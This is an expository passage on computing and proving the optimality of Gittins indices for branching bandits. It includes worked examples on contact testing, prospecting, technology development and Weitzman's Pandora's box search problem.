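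Most of this work is repetition, since each round's equations differ from the previous round's by only one state. State-elimination algorithms avoid the repetition by rewriting the problem after each round. Once they have computed the top state's index, they treat every visit to that state as part of the pull that led there, which leaves one fewer state. In the four-state example, state 1 has a 0.1 chance of staying in state 1 after a pull. It can also return through state 3, so eliminating state 3 raises the figure to 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.22, including the discount for the extra step.

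Earlier versions of this method took about n³ operations, and Chakravorty and Mahajan show how to reduce this to (2/3)n³. Niño-Mora's algorithm, which uses the structure of the linear program, also takes (2/3)n³. With 1,000 states, that is 500 times fewer operations than the plain version.

Solving a single system of n linear equations by standard elimination takes just as long, so Niño-Mora thought further improvement unlikely. But Gast, Gaujal and Khun (2022), in *Testing Indexability and Computing Whittle and Gittins Index in Subcubic Time*, found a method whose running time grows only as n^2.5286, using fast multiplication of large matrices. In practice, their program takes less than a second for 1,000 states and less than ten minutes for 15,000. Scully and Terenin describe this as the state of the art for finite chains.

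These methods don't carry over directly to discounted branching bandits, because they all depend on the equations being linear. If we already have the weights, the adaptive greedy algorithm takes on the order of L³ operations, with or without branching. Finding the weights is harder, because each round requires solving the nonlinear equations for φ with a new set of ranked types. The time this takes depends on how accurate the answer must be and how complicated the distributions of children are.

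Branching bandits also generally lack the separate families of types that make the index much faster to compute for ordinary bandits. At (2/3)n³ operations each, ten calculations with n = 100 take one hundredth as many operations as one with n = 1,000.

The equations become linear again if no pull ever yields more than one child, and the fast methods then apply. They are also linear when there is no discounting and the aim is to keep total waiting costs low. Bertsimas and Niño-Mora show that the expected time of a long pull is then

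E[Tᵢ] = E[Vᵢ] + Σⱼ E[Nᵢⱼ] · E[Tⱼ],

where the sum runs over the ranked types. Here the average numbers of children are enough, and they play the part that transition probabilities play in an ordinary bandit. Eliminating one type at a time therefore works as before. The average numbers must be small enough for the work to die out, since otherwise the expected times are infinite. Gast and colleagues' method would need some adapting, because it assumes probabilities that add up to 1, while a pull can have more than one child on average.

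Even a slow calculation may be acceptable, because the decision maker can do it once, before the first pull, and then look up the ranking. Meister and Kleinberg's tracer, for example, uses priorities computed before tracing begins. If there are too many types to rank, Chakravorty and Mahajan suggest computing each state's index only when that state occurs.

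## Computing the index on a tree whose outcomes are correlated

The largest-first algorithm works with types of options that can turn up any number of times. In many problems, the options are instead individual people to test or sites to drill, and the decision maker knows beforehand which options each one can unlock. These options form a known tree in which each node comes up at most once and a parent's result changes the odds for its children. We can compute every index on such a tree in a single pass from the leaves to the root.

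### Search with correlated payoffs

Keller and Oldale (2003), in *Branching bandits*, modelled a search for the best outcome among many multi-stage projects. An early version, *Exploring a Branching Structure* (1994), used the example of a firm doing research and development. The firm completes one stage at a time and learns from each. When projects begin with the same stages, what the firm learns from those stages applies to all of them. Keller (1998), in *Optimal learning through experimentation by microeconomic agents*, applied the model to job search and the choice of an occupation.

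The payoffs to different actions are therefore correlated. Keller and Oldale proved that it is still optimal to score each action separately by its reservation price, which is its Gittins index in lump-sum form. The searcher always takes the available action with the highest reservation price, and retires once the retirement reward m exceeds the reservation prices of all available actions.

To see why the correlation does no harm, suppose that a clinic wants to find infected people quickly. It can test A now, and A's partners B and C afterwards, whatever A's result. (In the contact-tracing model described earlier, only infected people named their contacts.) A is infected with probability 0.2. The chances for B and C depend on A:

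| A's result | B infected | C infected |
|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| negative | 0.1 | 0.05 |

B and C are independent given A's result, but strongly correlated before A is tested. B's overall chance of infection is 0.24 and C's is 0.14, so both would be infected with probability 0.034 if they were independent, but the true probability is 0.084. The clinic can't test B or C until it knows A's result, and after that, testing B reveals nothing new about C. We therefore only need to include A's result in the types of B and C, as we did with the oil survey.

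*Nested Search* (Zhang, 2026) gives the general condition for trees where only the best find counts: given the results on the path from the root to a node's parent, the node's own result must be independent of everything else in the tree except its descendants. One of Zhang's examples is a house buyer who looks at neighbourhoods, then streets, then individual houses. Two houses on the same street have more in common than two in different neighbourhoods, but the buyer sees the street before inspecting either house. If every option is attached directly to the root, the condition reduces to ordinary independence.

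The condition is sufficient only with the requirement that parents come first. If the clinic could test B before A, a positive result would raise A's chance of infection from 0.2 to 0.67 and C's from 0.14 to 0.35. Pulling one option would then change others that were already available. Scully and Terenin point out that such correlation invalidates the usual proof that the index policy is optimal.

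### The recursion

Keller and Oldale's proof builds on Whittle's retirement-reward argument. Zhang calls the proof non-constructive and notes that it gives no explicit formula for what the searcher earns. Choo and colleagues built an algorithm on two of Keller and Oldale's functions in *Adaptive Frontier Exploration on Graphs with Applications to Network-Based Disease Testing*. In their problem, a fixed rule picks the first person to test in each connected group, and everyone tested later must be a neighbour of someone already tested. If the network has no loops, each group is a tree rooted at the first person tested. The optimality theorem takes that person as given, so it doesn't guarantee that the rule picked the best place to start.

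Each pull reveals the node's label, such as "infected" or "not infected". Take a node whose parent has label b. Let φ(m) be the most one can expect from this node and its descendants, with the option of retiring for m at any time. Then

φ(m) = max{ m, Σᵥ P(v | b) · [r(v) + β · Φᵥ(m)] },

where P(v | b) is the probability that the node's label is v, r(v) is the reward for that label, and Φᵥ(m) is the value of the node's children, again with the option of retiring for m. If there are no children, Φᵥ(m) = m. Otherwise

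Φᵥ(m) = M − ∫ Πⱼ φⱼ′(k) dk,

with the integral running from k = m to k = M. The product runs over the children j, each with its own function φⱼ for a parent with label v, and φⱼ′ is the slope of that function. M is any retirement reward large enough that the decision maker would take it at once. (In the previous section φ stood for an expected discount. Here it is a value, and the expected discount is its slope.)

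We can derive the product by starting with one node. If the retirement reward rises by a small amount, the decision maker collects the extra only on retiring, at some time T, so it is worth β^T times as much today. Adjusting the plan to the new reward adds nothing at the margin, because the old plan was already optimal. The slope of φ at m is therefore E[β^T], the expected discount when the decision maker abandons the subtree and retires. *Optimal Sequential Exploration* (Brown and Smith, 2013), a study of where to drill in a North Sea oil and gas field, uses the same fact.

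Now suppose there are two children. The decision maker retires only after abandoning both subtrees, having spent T₁ steps in one and T₂ in the other. Each subtree stays frozen while the other is in use, so switching between them doesn't change either number, and retirement comes after T₁ + T₂ steps. The discount at retirement is β^T₁ · β^T₂. The subtrees are independent given the parent's label, so the expected discount is the product of the expected values of β^T₁ and β^T₂. The slope of Φ is therefore the product of the children's slopes.

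The integral then recovers Φ from its slope. At m = M the decision maker retires at once, so Φ(M) = M, and moving down from M to m subtracts the area under the slope. Any M above the highest index among the children gives the same result. Above that index the decision maker wouldn't start any of them, so every slope is 1, and raising M by 50 adds 50 to both the first term and the integral, which cancel.

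This argument assumes that the best order of work within a subtree is the same for every m. This holds in a tree because the indices of the descendants determine the order and m determines only where to stop. For options where the best way of working changes with m, Brown and Smith show that the same integral gives an upper bound on the value, which may not be exact.

### Checking the prospecting example

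We can test the recursion on option P from the previous section, which costs 1 and unlocks two G's with probability 1/2. Each G pays 10 once, and β = 0.9. For a single G,

φ(m) = max{m, 10 + 0.9m}.

The two expressions are equal at m = 100, which is G's index as a lump sum. The slope is 0.9 below 100, because the decision maker pulls G once and then retires, and 1 above 100.

With two G's, the slope below 100 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Taking M = 100 gives

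Φ(m) = 100 − 0.81 × (100 − m) = 19 + 0.81m.

This is what it should be, since the two G's yield 10 and 9, and retirement follows two steps from now. If P fails there is nothing left to pull, so Φ(m) = m. Pulling P is therefore worth

−1 + 0.9 × [½ × (19 + 0.81m) + ½ × m] = 7.55 + 0.8145m.

This equals m at m = 40.7. If the retirement reward is any higher, the decision maker abandons P without pulling it. A reward of 40.7 is equivalent to an income of 4.07 per step, which is the same index as before. The slope, 0.8145, also matches the earlier value of E[β^T] for P's long pull.

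In the recursion, the index is the smallest m at which φ(m) = m. The definition printed in the paper by Choo and colleagues uses φ(m) ≥ m instead. That condition holds for every m, because φ(m) is the maximum of m and another quantity, so a program that followed the definition literally would give every node an index of 0.

The paper also considers only values of m from 0 upwards, so every option that isn't worth starting gets an index of 0. This is harmless if the decision maker can stop at any time, and it can't arise when no test has a negative reward. But if they must eventually do all the unpleasant jobs, the order matters because it is better to postpone the larger losses, so we should let m go below 0. A single job that loses 2 then has an index of −20 and one that loses 5 has an index of −50, so the smaller loss comes first.

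### When the parent's result changes the odds

In the clinic example, let each infection found be worth 1, with β = 0.9. B and C have no further contacts, so for either of them, if the probability of infection is p, then φ(m) = max{m, p + 0.9m}. The two expressions are equal at m = 10p, which is the index. After a positive result for A, B's index is 8 and C's is 5. After a negative result, they are 1 and 0.5.

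Suppose that A tests positive. The product of the two slopes is 1 when m is above 8, 0.9 between 5 and 8, and 0.81 below 5. For m below 5, integrating down from 8 gives

Φ₊(m) = 8 − 0.9 × 3 − 0.81 × (5 − m) = 1.25 + 0.81m.

This is the value of testing B, then C, and then retiring. If A tests negative and m is at least 1, neither partner is worth testing and Φ₋(m) = m. For m between 1 and 5, testing A is therefore worth

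0.2 × [1 + 0.9 × (1.25 + 0.81m)] + 0.8 × 0.9m = 0.425 + 0.8658m.

This equals m at 3.17, so A's index is 3.17 as a lump sum, or 0.317 per step. For lower values of m the clinic would do more testing before it gave up, and the function changes accordingly:

| Retirement reward m | φ(m) for A | Tests before retiring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.529 + 0.729m | A, B and C |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.497 + 0.794m | A and B, and C if A is positive |
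| 1 to 3.17 | 0.425 + 0.866m | A, and both partners if A is positive |
| above 3.17 | m | none |

The slope in each row is the expected discount at the moment of retiring. In the top row the clinic always does three tests, so the slope is 0.9³ = 0.729. In the third row it does one test with probability 0.8 and three with probability 0.2, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.729 = 0.866.

If the model used only the overall chances of infection, 0.24 for B and 0.14 for C regardless of A's result, A's index would be (0.2 + 0.9 × 0.24)/1.9 = 0.219 instead of the correct 0.317. Suppose the clinic could also test D, who has no contacts and is infected with probability 0.25. The simplified model would put D first, as would a clinic that always tests the person most likely to be infected. The correct index puts A first, because a positive result would give the clinic two very promising people to test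 next, and after a negative one it can turn to D straight away.

The formula for Φ also gives the value of a whole frontier. With A and D both available and no retirement reward, we integrate the product of their slopes from 0 up to A's index. The area is 2.432, so Φ(0) = 3.167 − 2.432 = 0.735. Following the index policy through every possible result gives the same total. Testing D first, and then A, B and C, earns 0.726. The loss is only about 1% because testing D first delays A by just one test.

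### Straight lines and running time

To use the recursion on a large tree, a computer has to store φ for every value of m. This is easy because φ and Φ are piecewise linear, as Choo and colleagues prove. For a node without children, there are at most two segments, one for pulling the node and one for retiring. The slope is constant on each segment, so the product of the children's slopes is a step function, and its integral is piecewise linear. Taking a weighted average over labels and then comparing the result with m keeps the function piecewise linear. By induction, φ and Φ are piecewise linear at every node up to the root.

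The number of segments also stays manageable. φ can bend only at the index of the node itself or of one of its descendants, because those are the values of m at which the decision maker stops wanting to pull them. For A, the bends are at 0.5, 1 and 3.17, which are the indices of C after a negative result, B after a negative result, and A itself. A tree with n nodes and |Σ| possible labels has at most n|Σ| combinations of a node and its parent's label, so no function has more than n|Σ| bends. The computer can therefore store each function exactly as a short list of segments, without trying values of m on a grid.

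The algorithm begins with the nodes that have no children and processes a parent once all its children are done:

1. For each label the parent could have, multiply the slopes of the children's functions and integrate to get Φ.
2. For each label the grandparent could have, average over the parent's possible labels to get the value of pulling the parent, and take the larger of that and m. This is φ.
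3. Store φ for use higher up the tree, and record the point where it meets m as the index.

Storing the functions avoids recalculating each descendant's function for every combination of labels above it. The number of combinations grows exponentially with depth, but when the functions are stored, the bound on the running time doesn't depend on the depth of the tree.

Choo and colleagues calculate that the running time grows at most in proportion to n²|Σ|². They count on the order of n|Σ| operations on functions, each of which processes up to about n|Σ| segments. The algorithm also looks up on the order of n|Σ|² conditional probabilities. Their count of operations seems slightly too low, since step 2 produces |Σ| functions for each node and each function is an average over |Σ| labels. Including these averages raises the bound to n²|Σ|³. For tests that are either positive or negative, the difference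 is at most a factor of two. Under either bound, doubling the number of people in the tree makes the computation take up to about four times as long. Computing the indices for one of the large real networks in their experiments took about 25 seconds on a laptop.

The paper presents this as the first efficient implementation for discrete branching bandits with history-dependent rewards. The largest-first algorithm would also work, with each combination of node and parent's label as a type. On a tree, each round needs only one pass, and there are up to n|Σ| rounds, so the total running time is again on the order of n²|Σ|³. The recursion is more convenient because a single pass covers every possible cut-off. At any m, the slope of φ is the expected discount for a long pull that includes exactly the descendants with indices above m. The functions also give the value of any frontier, as with A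 and D.

Both methods become slow if a node's odds depend on more than its parent's result. In Zhang's model, they can depend on the results of all the node's ancestors. We can reduce this to the simpler case by letting a label record all relevant results further up the tree, but then the number of labels may grow very fast. With two possible results per node and ten relevant ancestors, there are 1,024 histories to distinguish.

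The probabilities are usually estimates, and errors in them carry over to the index. Choo and colleagues bound the resulting error. Suppose the largest reward is 1, no expected reward is wrong by more than ε, and no transition probability is wrong by more than δ. Then the calculated value of a test is within ε/(1−β) + βδ/(1−β)² of the true value. With β = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.01, the bound is 1. Testing A, B and C is worth only 0.53 in total, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a tree this small.

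Recalculating the index with different odds is more informative. If B's chance of infection after a positive result for A is 0.6 instead of 0.8, A's index falls from 0.317 to 0.290, which is still higher than D's. With the other odds unchanged, the clinic should test D first only if A's own chance of infection falls from 0.2 to below 0.147.

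## Why the highest index is the right choice, and which conditions this needs

In the examples so far, comparing the index policy with the other orders of work showed that it was best, but a proof has to cover every possible frontier. For finitely many types, Tsitsiklis found a short proof by induction. It compares two pulls, finds a type that should always go first, absorbs that type into the others, and repeats the argument with one type fewer. *Stochastic Search in a Forest Revisited* (Sethuraman and Tsitsiklis, 2007) gives these steps for options that unlock others, in a model where each option comes up at most once. If types can recur, only the second step needs a small change.

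### The proof for finitely many types

Suppose that options 1 and 2 are both available, and the decision maker is about to pull both, one straight after the other. Let R₁ be the expected reward of pulling option 1, discounted to the start of the pull, and let α₁ = E[β^V₁] be the expected discount over the pull. A reward of 1 that arrives just after the pull is then worth α₁ just before it. Pulling option 1 first earns R₁ + α₁R₂, and pulling option 2 first earns R₂ + α₂R₁. The situation afterwards is the same either way, since the two pulls take the same total time and yield the same children. Option 1 should therefore go first exactly when

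R₁ + α₁R₂ ≥ R₂ + α₂R₁, or equivalently R₁/(1 − α₁) ≥ R₂/(1 − α₂).

Each side of the second inequality depends on only one option and is the ratio from the first round of the largest-first algorithm, expressed as a lump sum. For example, let β = 0.9 per day, and suppose one job takes a day and has R = 10, while another takes three days and has R = 25. The ratios are 10/0.1 = 100 and 25/0.271 = 92.3, so the one-day job goes first. That order earns 10 + 0.9 × 25 = 32.5, while the reverse order earns 25 + 0.729 × 10 = 32.3.

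This comparison already uses most of the theorem's conditions. Apart from the discount, option 2 must be worth the same after the first pull as before it, so its state must not change while it waits, and the first pull must reveal nothing about it. The discount must depend on the length of the delay, not on the date, and no deadline can cut the work short. Only one pull can be under way at a time. Changing the order must not itself reduce the total reward.

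The second step shows that it is always optimal to pull an option of the type with the highest ratio, the top type, as soon as one is available. Suppose that a policy does a block of other work first. Let W be the expected discounted reward of the block, and A the expected discount over it, counting the discount as 0 in cases where the decision maker never pulls the top option. Each pull in the block earns at most the top ratio times the expected fall in the discount factor during that pull, which is 1 − α for a single pull on its own. These falls add up to 1 − A over the whole block, so W/(1 − A) is at most the top ratio. Repeating the swap with the block in place of option 2 shows that moving the top option to the front loses nothing. Its children can wait until the block is finished.

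In Sethuraman and Tsitsiklis's model, swapping single pulls is enough. Nothing recurs there, and the decision maker continues until the process ends or no options remain. If a policy ever passes over the top option, at some point it must pull another option immediately before the top one. Swapping those two pulls loses nothing and removes one such lapse, and we can repeat this until none are left.

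So whenever a top option is available, pulling it is an optimal first move. With bounded, discounted rewards, a policy that always makes an optimal first move is optimal overall.

The third step removes the top type. If pulling a parent unlocks an option of the top type, the decision maker pulls that option next. We can therefore treat the parent's pull and any pulls of top-type descendants that directly follow it as one longer pull, with its own reward, duration and children. Doing this for every other type leaves a branching bandit with one type fewer.

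For this to work, the outcome of the longer pull must depend only on the type that starts it. So children can depend only on their parent's type, and each child can have only one parent. If an option needed two finished parents, the effect of pulling one would depend on whether the other was finished. There must also be only one way to carry out a pull, or R and α would not be single numbers.

The last step is to repeat the argument until every type has a rank. In the prospecting example, G is the top type, and absorbing it turns P into a pull with R = 7.55 and α = 0.8145. Only P and S remain, so a single swap decides their order. Pulling P first earns 7.55 + 0.8145 × 3 = 9.99, and pulling S first earns 3 + 0.9 × 7.55 = 9.80, the same totals as before. Absorbing the top type can't raise another type above it, because the new ratio is an average of the type's own ratio and the top ratio. The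 top ratio therefore never increases from one round to the next, as Sethuraman and Tsitsiklis point out.

We still need to show that the ratio at which a type gets its rank is its Gittins index. Suppose the decision maker can choose between one option of some type and a steady income. We can treat the income as one more type. No pull creates it, so adding it doesn't change any other type's ratio. By the theorem, the decision maker should start with the option if its ratio, converted to income per step, is higher than the steady income. The ratio is therefore the income at which starting the option and leaving it are equally good, which is how we defined the index.

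Following the proof's procedure literally would be slow, because the number of possible sets of children can grow exponentially as types absorb one another. The largest-first algorithm avoids this by calculating only the reward and expected discount of each long pull.

### Pulls that affect everything equally

The frozen condition is slightly stronger than the proof needs. In the swap, pulling one option affects the others only through α, which multiplies the value of everything that comes later. The proof also allows other effects if they multiply all later values by a common factor.

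For example, a pull may end the whole process. Sethuraman and Tsitsiklis's model has no discounting, but each attempt ends the process with probability λ, so 1 − λ replaces α and the ratio is R/λ. Their model generalises one by Denardo, Rothblum and Van der Heyden, in which a firm tries to develop a technology and stops at the first success.

Suppose that success is worth 20 to a firm, and there are two routes to it. A direct attempt costs 3 and works with probability 0.3. The other route starts with a feasibility study, which costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.5. If the study succeeds, the firm can build a prototype, which costs 2 and works with probability 0.5.

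| Activity | R | λ | R/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.5 × 20 − 2 = 8 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Direct attempt | 0.3 × 20 − 3 = 3 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Study, followed by the prototype if possible | −1 + ½ × 8 = 3 | 0.25 | 12 |

Each route has an expected profit of 3 when taken alone, but the study should come first. The overall chance of success is 47.5% in either order. Starting with the study has an expected cost of 4.25, compared with 4.40 for starting with the direct attempt, so the expected profit is 5.25 instead of 5.10.

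Alternative jobs aren't frozen in Weiss's sense, because one success makes the others pointless. They still fit the theorem here because a success ends all the firm's work. If some of that work continued after a success, the factor would not be the same for every option, and the swap argument would fail.

Wu and Zhou allow a pull to increase the value of later rewards. In their example, completing a job especially well earns a 20% bonus on all future work. With β = 0.9, the bonus raises the discount factor for that pull from 0.9 to 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. Their theorem still holds if the expected factor for every type is at most some fixed number below 1. If the worker earns the bonus half the time, the expected factor is 0.99, which meets this condition. At 60% it is 1.008, and the theorem no longer applies.

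Without this requirement, an index rule can fail. In 1980 Nash claimed that an index rule is optimal for bandits in which the states of the other options multiply an option's reward, and the claim was widely accepted. Wu and Zhou found a counterexample in which working on one option increases the value of the other faster than discounting reduces it. Nash's rule always chooses the first option, so the total reward is limited, however large the second option's reward is. Wu and Zhou proved that the rule is valid if the expected factor meets their requirement.

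### A checklist

Each condition corresponds to a question about the real problem. If the answer to every question is yes, the proof applies.

| Condition | Where the proof uses it | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Unpulled options stay frozen | Swap | If nobody worked on anything for a month, would every option be just as we left it? |
| Outcomes, including children, depend only on the option's type | Swap and merging | Once we know an option's type, would results from elsewhere leave our expectations about it unchanged? |
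| Each child has one parent | Merging | Is finishing a single option always enough to unlock the next? |
| One pull at a time | Swap | Does each pull end before the next one starts? |
| Exponential discounting, no deadline | Swap | Would we rank the same options in the same order if we had to choose a year later? |
| No cost of switching | Swap | Does a pull take the same time and pay the same whatever we did just before it? |
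| No choice inside a pull | Merging | Having decided to work on an option, is there only one way to do it? |

The first question excludes ordinary discounting and any other effect that multiplies the value of everything equally. If any answer in the table is "no", the proof fails, but the index policy may still be good, or even optimal for some other reason. Scully and Terenin call the optimality theorem "rather fragile" but give several examples of problems it doesn't cover where the index policy performs well.

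The proof also relies on the objective being an expected total. Sethuraman and Tsitsiklis extend it to decision makers who care about risk and have exponential utility. For someone who seeks risk, a total reward of x has utility e^(θx), for some constant θ > 0. The utility of a total is the product of the utilities of its parts, so we can compare two neighbouring pulls without knowing what the decision maker has earned so far. The ratio becomes λR/(1 − (1 − λ)R), where R is now the expected utility of one attempt, and types for which the denominator isn't positive go first. A similar ranking works for someone who avoids risk. With most other utility functions, the order could depend on past earnings, so a fixed ranking of types would not be enough.

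### Why a subtree can have a value of its own

The last condition in the table might seem to rule out branching. Pulling a parent involves no choice, but its index depends on later pulls of its descendants, and the decision maker must choose which of them to pull. A parent together with its descendants is therefore a superprocess, which is an option with a further choice inside it. In general, we can't value a superprocess in isolation, because the best way to work on it may depend on what else is available. For example, a mechanic who can do a repair quickly or thoroughly might do it quickly when a well-paid job is waiting, and thoroughly otherwise.

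A subtree doesn't have this problem. Suppose the parent from the first section, whose two children pay 10 and 6, is finished. If the alternative is a steady income of 8, the decision maker pulls the better child and then takes the income. If the income is 5, they pull both children, and if it is 12, they pull neither. The income determines how many children they pull, but they should never pull the weaker one first.

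This property, which we can call invariance, still holds when the alternatives are other options on the frontier. If one of these has an index of 8, the decision maker pulls it after the better child and before the weaker one. This interrupts work on the subtree but doesn't change the order of pulls within it. We can therefore calculate a parent's index without knowing what else will be on the frontier.

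The general version of this requirement is the Whittle condition. In each state of a superprocess, the same way of working on it must be best for every retirement reward that makes working better than retiring. Scully and Terenin explain that we can check this separately for each superprocess, and that the index policy is optimal if they all satisfy it. The policy then works on the superprocess with the highest index, using the best way for its current state.

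For a tree of limited depth, we can work up from the bottom to show that every subtree satisfies the condition. An option without children involves no choice of what to work on, so it satisfies the condition. The next step is a parent whose children's subtrees all satisfy it. After the parent's pull ends, these subtrees are independent superprocesses, and retirement is a further alternative. By Whittle's result, the decision maker should either retire or work on the subtree with the highest index, following the choices already fixed within that subtree. What to work on doesn't depend on the retirement reward, so the parent's subtree satisfies the condition too. We can repeat this step up to the root.

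The induction proves the same property one type at a time. Merging is possible only because the decision maker pulls a newly unlocked top option immediately, whatever else is on the frontier. If the best next pull inside a subtree depended on the options outside it, merging could produce several longer pulls, each with its own R and α, so there would be no single ratio to rank.

### Whittle's retirement argument

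Whittle's proof starts with a formula for what the index policy earns, instead of removing types one by one, and then shows that no other first move can do better. Wu and Zhou give a simplified version that also works for infinitely many types.

We multiply the slopes of the separate options, as functions of the retirement reward m, and integrate the product, as we did for a whole frontier in the previous section.

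Now suppose the decision maker pulls some option u first and follows the index policy afterwards. We want to find their loss compared with following the index policy from the start. We begin with the case where u is the only option. Let ℓ(m) be the loss from pulling u once when a retirement reward of m is on offer. If m is at most u's index, pulling u is right and ℓ(m) = 0. If m is higher, the decision maker should have retired at once, so ℓ(m) is positive.

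With other options present, let g(m) be the product of their slopes, not including u's. These options stay frozen while the decision maker pulls u, so g(m) is a common factor in the slopes of both plans' values. The slope of the loss on the whole frontier is therefore g(m) times the slope of ℓ(m). Integrating this by parts gives the loss when there is no retirement reward:

loss from pulling u first = ∫ ℓ(m) dg(m).

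To get the loss from pulling u first, we multiply the loss ℓ(m) that u would cause on its own at each value of m by the increase in g at that value, and add up the results. Above the highest index among the other options, g equals 1 and doesn't increase. If u's index is at least that high, ℓ(m) is 0 everywhere that g increases, so the total loss is 0. If another option has a higher index, g increases at that index, where ℓ(m) is positive, so pulling u first causes a loss. A policy that sometimes picks an option with a lower index therefore can't be optimal.

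The formula gives the loss from pulling S before P in the prospecting example. P's index is 40.7 as a lump sum, and its slope rises there from 0.8145 to 1, an increase of 0.1855. If the only alternative to S were retiring for 40.7, pulling S and then retiring would earn 3 + 0.9 × 40.7 = 39.63, which is 1.07 less than retiring at once. The loss is therefore 0.1855 × 1.07 = 0.20, the same product as in the linear programming calculation.

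The induction is more elementary and leads directly to an algorithm, but it only works if we can list the types and remove them one at a time. Whittle's argument needs more mathematics, but it also gives the value of a frontier and exactly how much value a mistake loses. It doesn't involve counting types, and Scully and Terenin say it works essentially whenever dynamic programming does. They also find it easier to extend to superprocesses, including approximate results for those that fail the Whittle condition.

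### How general the theorem is

Weiss's proof in *Branching bandit processes* covers finitely many types with bounded, discounted rewards. With infinitely many types, the induction may be unable to start. For example, if the types have single-pull ratios 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3, …, no type has the highest ratio. Even if one of the remaining types always has the highest ratio, removing types one at a time might never reach a given type.

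For ordinary bandits, other proofs avoid this limitation. Cowan and Katehakis's *Multiarmed Bandits under General Depreciation and Commitment*, for instance, treats processes with uncountably many states, and it allows the future to depend on more than the current state. For branching bandits, the main results differ in the types and objectives they cover:

| Proof | Types | Objective |
|---|---|---|
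| *Branching bandit processes* | finitely many | discounted total |
| Bertsimas and Niño-Mora | finitely many | discounted total, or undiscounted waiting costs |
| Sethuraman and Tsitsiklis | finitely many, each option at most once | total until the process ends |
| Wu and Zhou | any number, including a continuum | discounted total |
| Scully and Terenin (ordinary bandits only) | any number | discounted total, or total until one option reaches an end state |

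Wu and Zhou's theorem fills much of the gap that Scully and Terenin see between the branching case and their own theorem. For example, it allows a job's remaining time to be any positive number, whereas Weiss would need to round it to one of finitely many values. Wu and Zhou's theorem does require that the frontier start with finitely many options and that each pull yield finitely many children.

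Their requirement that the expected discount stay below 1 by a fixed margin matters even when no pull earns a bonus. Without it, pulls could keep getting shorter, so that infinitely many fit into a finite time. The requirement holds if every pull lasts at least some minimum time, such as a minute.

Wu and Zhou state no bound on the rewards, although with infinitely many types their use of dynamic programming seems to need one, or some other guarantee that the total is finite. Their formulas also cover only indices of 0 or more. This isn't a real restriction when rewards are bounded, because adding the same income throughout raises every index by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

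The main gap is therefore undiscounted problems with infinitely many types. Scully and Terenin mention a proof for one such class, in which the searcher keeps only the best find. For the rest, they suggest showing that every branching process satisfies the Whittle condition in a suitable sense, and then using dynamic programming as they do for ordinary bandits. Arguing from the bottom of the tree upwards establishes the Whittle condition when the depth is limited, but this doesn't work if descendants can go on appearing forever, because the tree may then have no bottom.

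## When only the best find is kept

In the problems so far, the decision maker collects every reward, but in many searches only the best result counts. A firm that develops two processes for making the same product will use only the better one, and someone who views ten houses buys one. The searcher earns the best prize found, minus the cost of looking. An index policy is still optimal for this objective without any discounting, even when the searcher has to unlock some of the options.

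### Weitzman's rule

Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves the case where every option is available from the start. The options are closed boxes. Opening a box costs c and reveals a prize X. The prizes are independent, and the searcher knows their distributions. The searcher can stop at any time and take the best prize found so far, but can't take a box without opening it. Allowing that would make the problem much harder.

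Suppose that the searcher already has a prize of z and only one box is left. Opening it helps only if X is larger than z, so the expected gain is E[max(X − z, 0)]. The box's reservation value is the z at which this gain just covers the cost:

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c.

Weitzman's rule is to open the box with the highest reservation value and stop once the best prize found exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. The reservation value is the Gittins index in lump-sum form, with the prize in hand as the retirement reward.

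Suppose a box is worth opening on its own, and it holds a prize R with probability p and is otherwise empty. The equation becomes p(R − z) = c, so z = R − c/p, which is the expected net gain, pR − c, divided by the probability of success. If every box might hold the same prize, the searcher should start with the one that has the highest chance of success per unit of cost.

In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop two technologies and will use only the better one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. If we ignore the time that development takes, alpha alone is worth 62.5 and omega alone is worth 28, but it is better to start with omega because its reservation value is 140 and alpha's is only 70. A department that starts with alpha will always go on to develop omega,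 because even a saving of 100 is below 140. If it starts with omega, it can skip alpha whenever omega succeeds, which reduces the expected development cost by 0.2 × 15 = 3. Starting with omega is therefore worth 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with alpha.

Weitzman's version adds interest of 10% per period and makes omega take twice as long as alpha. The delays make the formula for the reservation value slightly longer, but omega still goes first. That order is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. The difference is small here, but Scully and Terenin point out that always opening the box with the largest immediate expected gain can do arbitrarily worse than the optimal policy.

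Alpha's reservation value would be the same if its lower saving were any number below 70 instead of 55. The lower saving affects how much the search is worth but not when to develop alpha, because the reason to open a box early is the chance of a result good enough to end the search. For the same reason, a wider spread of prizes with the same average can raise a box's reservation value but never lower it. This assumes that the searcher is free to continue. If the department could develop only one technology, it should choose alpha.

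### Boxes that unlock other boxes

Weitzman noted that his model left out research in stages, where a firm can back out halfway, and warned that the rule "does not readily generalize". In *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints*, Boodaghians, Lazos and colleagues (2020) showed that it does generalize to trees, where the searcher can open a box only after opening its parent. Any box may hold a prize, and the prizes are still independent.

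Suppose that there are three boxes:

- K costs 1.5 and holds 14 with probability 1/2.
- A costs 1 and holds nothing, but unlocks B.
- B costs 1 and holds 14 with probability 1/2.

K's reservation value is 14 − 1.5/0.5 = 11, and B's is 12. Weitzman's formula gives A a value of −1, since opening A and then stopping costs 1 and yields nothing. Someone who relied on that formula would never open A. They would open K, stop regardless of what it held, and earn 5.5 on average.

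To value A correctly, we have to include what it leads to. Boodaghians and colleagues begin with a line of boxes 1 to n, each of which unlocks the next. The order is fixed, so the searcher only has to decide when to stop. Let τ be the last box opened by someone who has a prize of z, opens box i and then continues optimally. The generalised reservation value of box i is the smallest z for which

E[max(max(Xᵢ, …, X_τ) − z, 0) − (cᵢ + … + c_τ)] = 0.

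The stopping point τ is random because it depends on what the boxes contain. For the last box in the line, τ = n and the equation is Weitzman's.

We can find these values by working backwards. Let Φᵢ(x) be the most that the searcher can expect if the best prize so far is x and box i is next. Then

Φᵢ(x) = max{x, −cᵢ + E[Φᵢ₊₁(max(x, Xᵢ))]},

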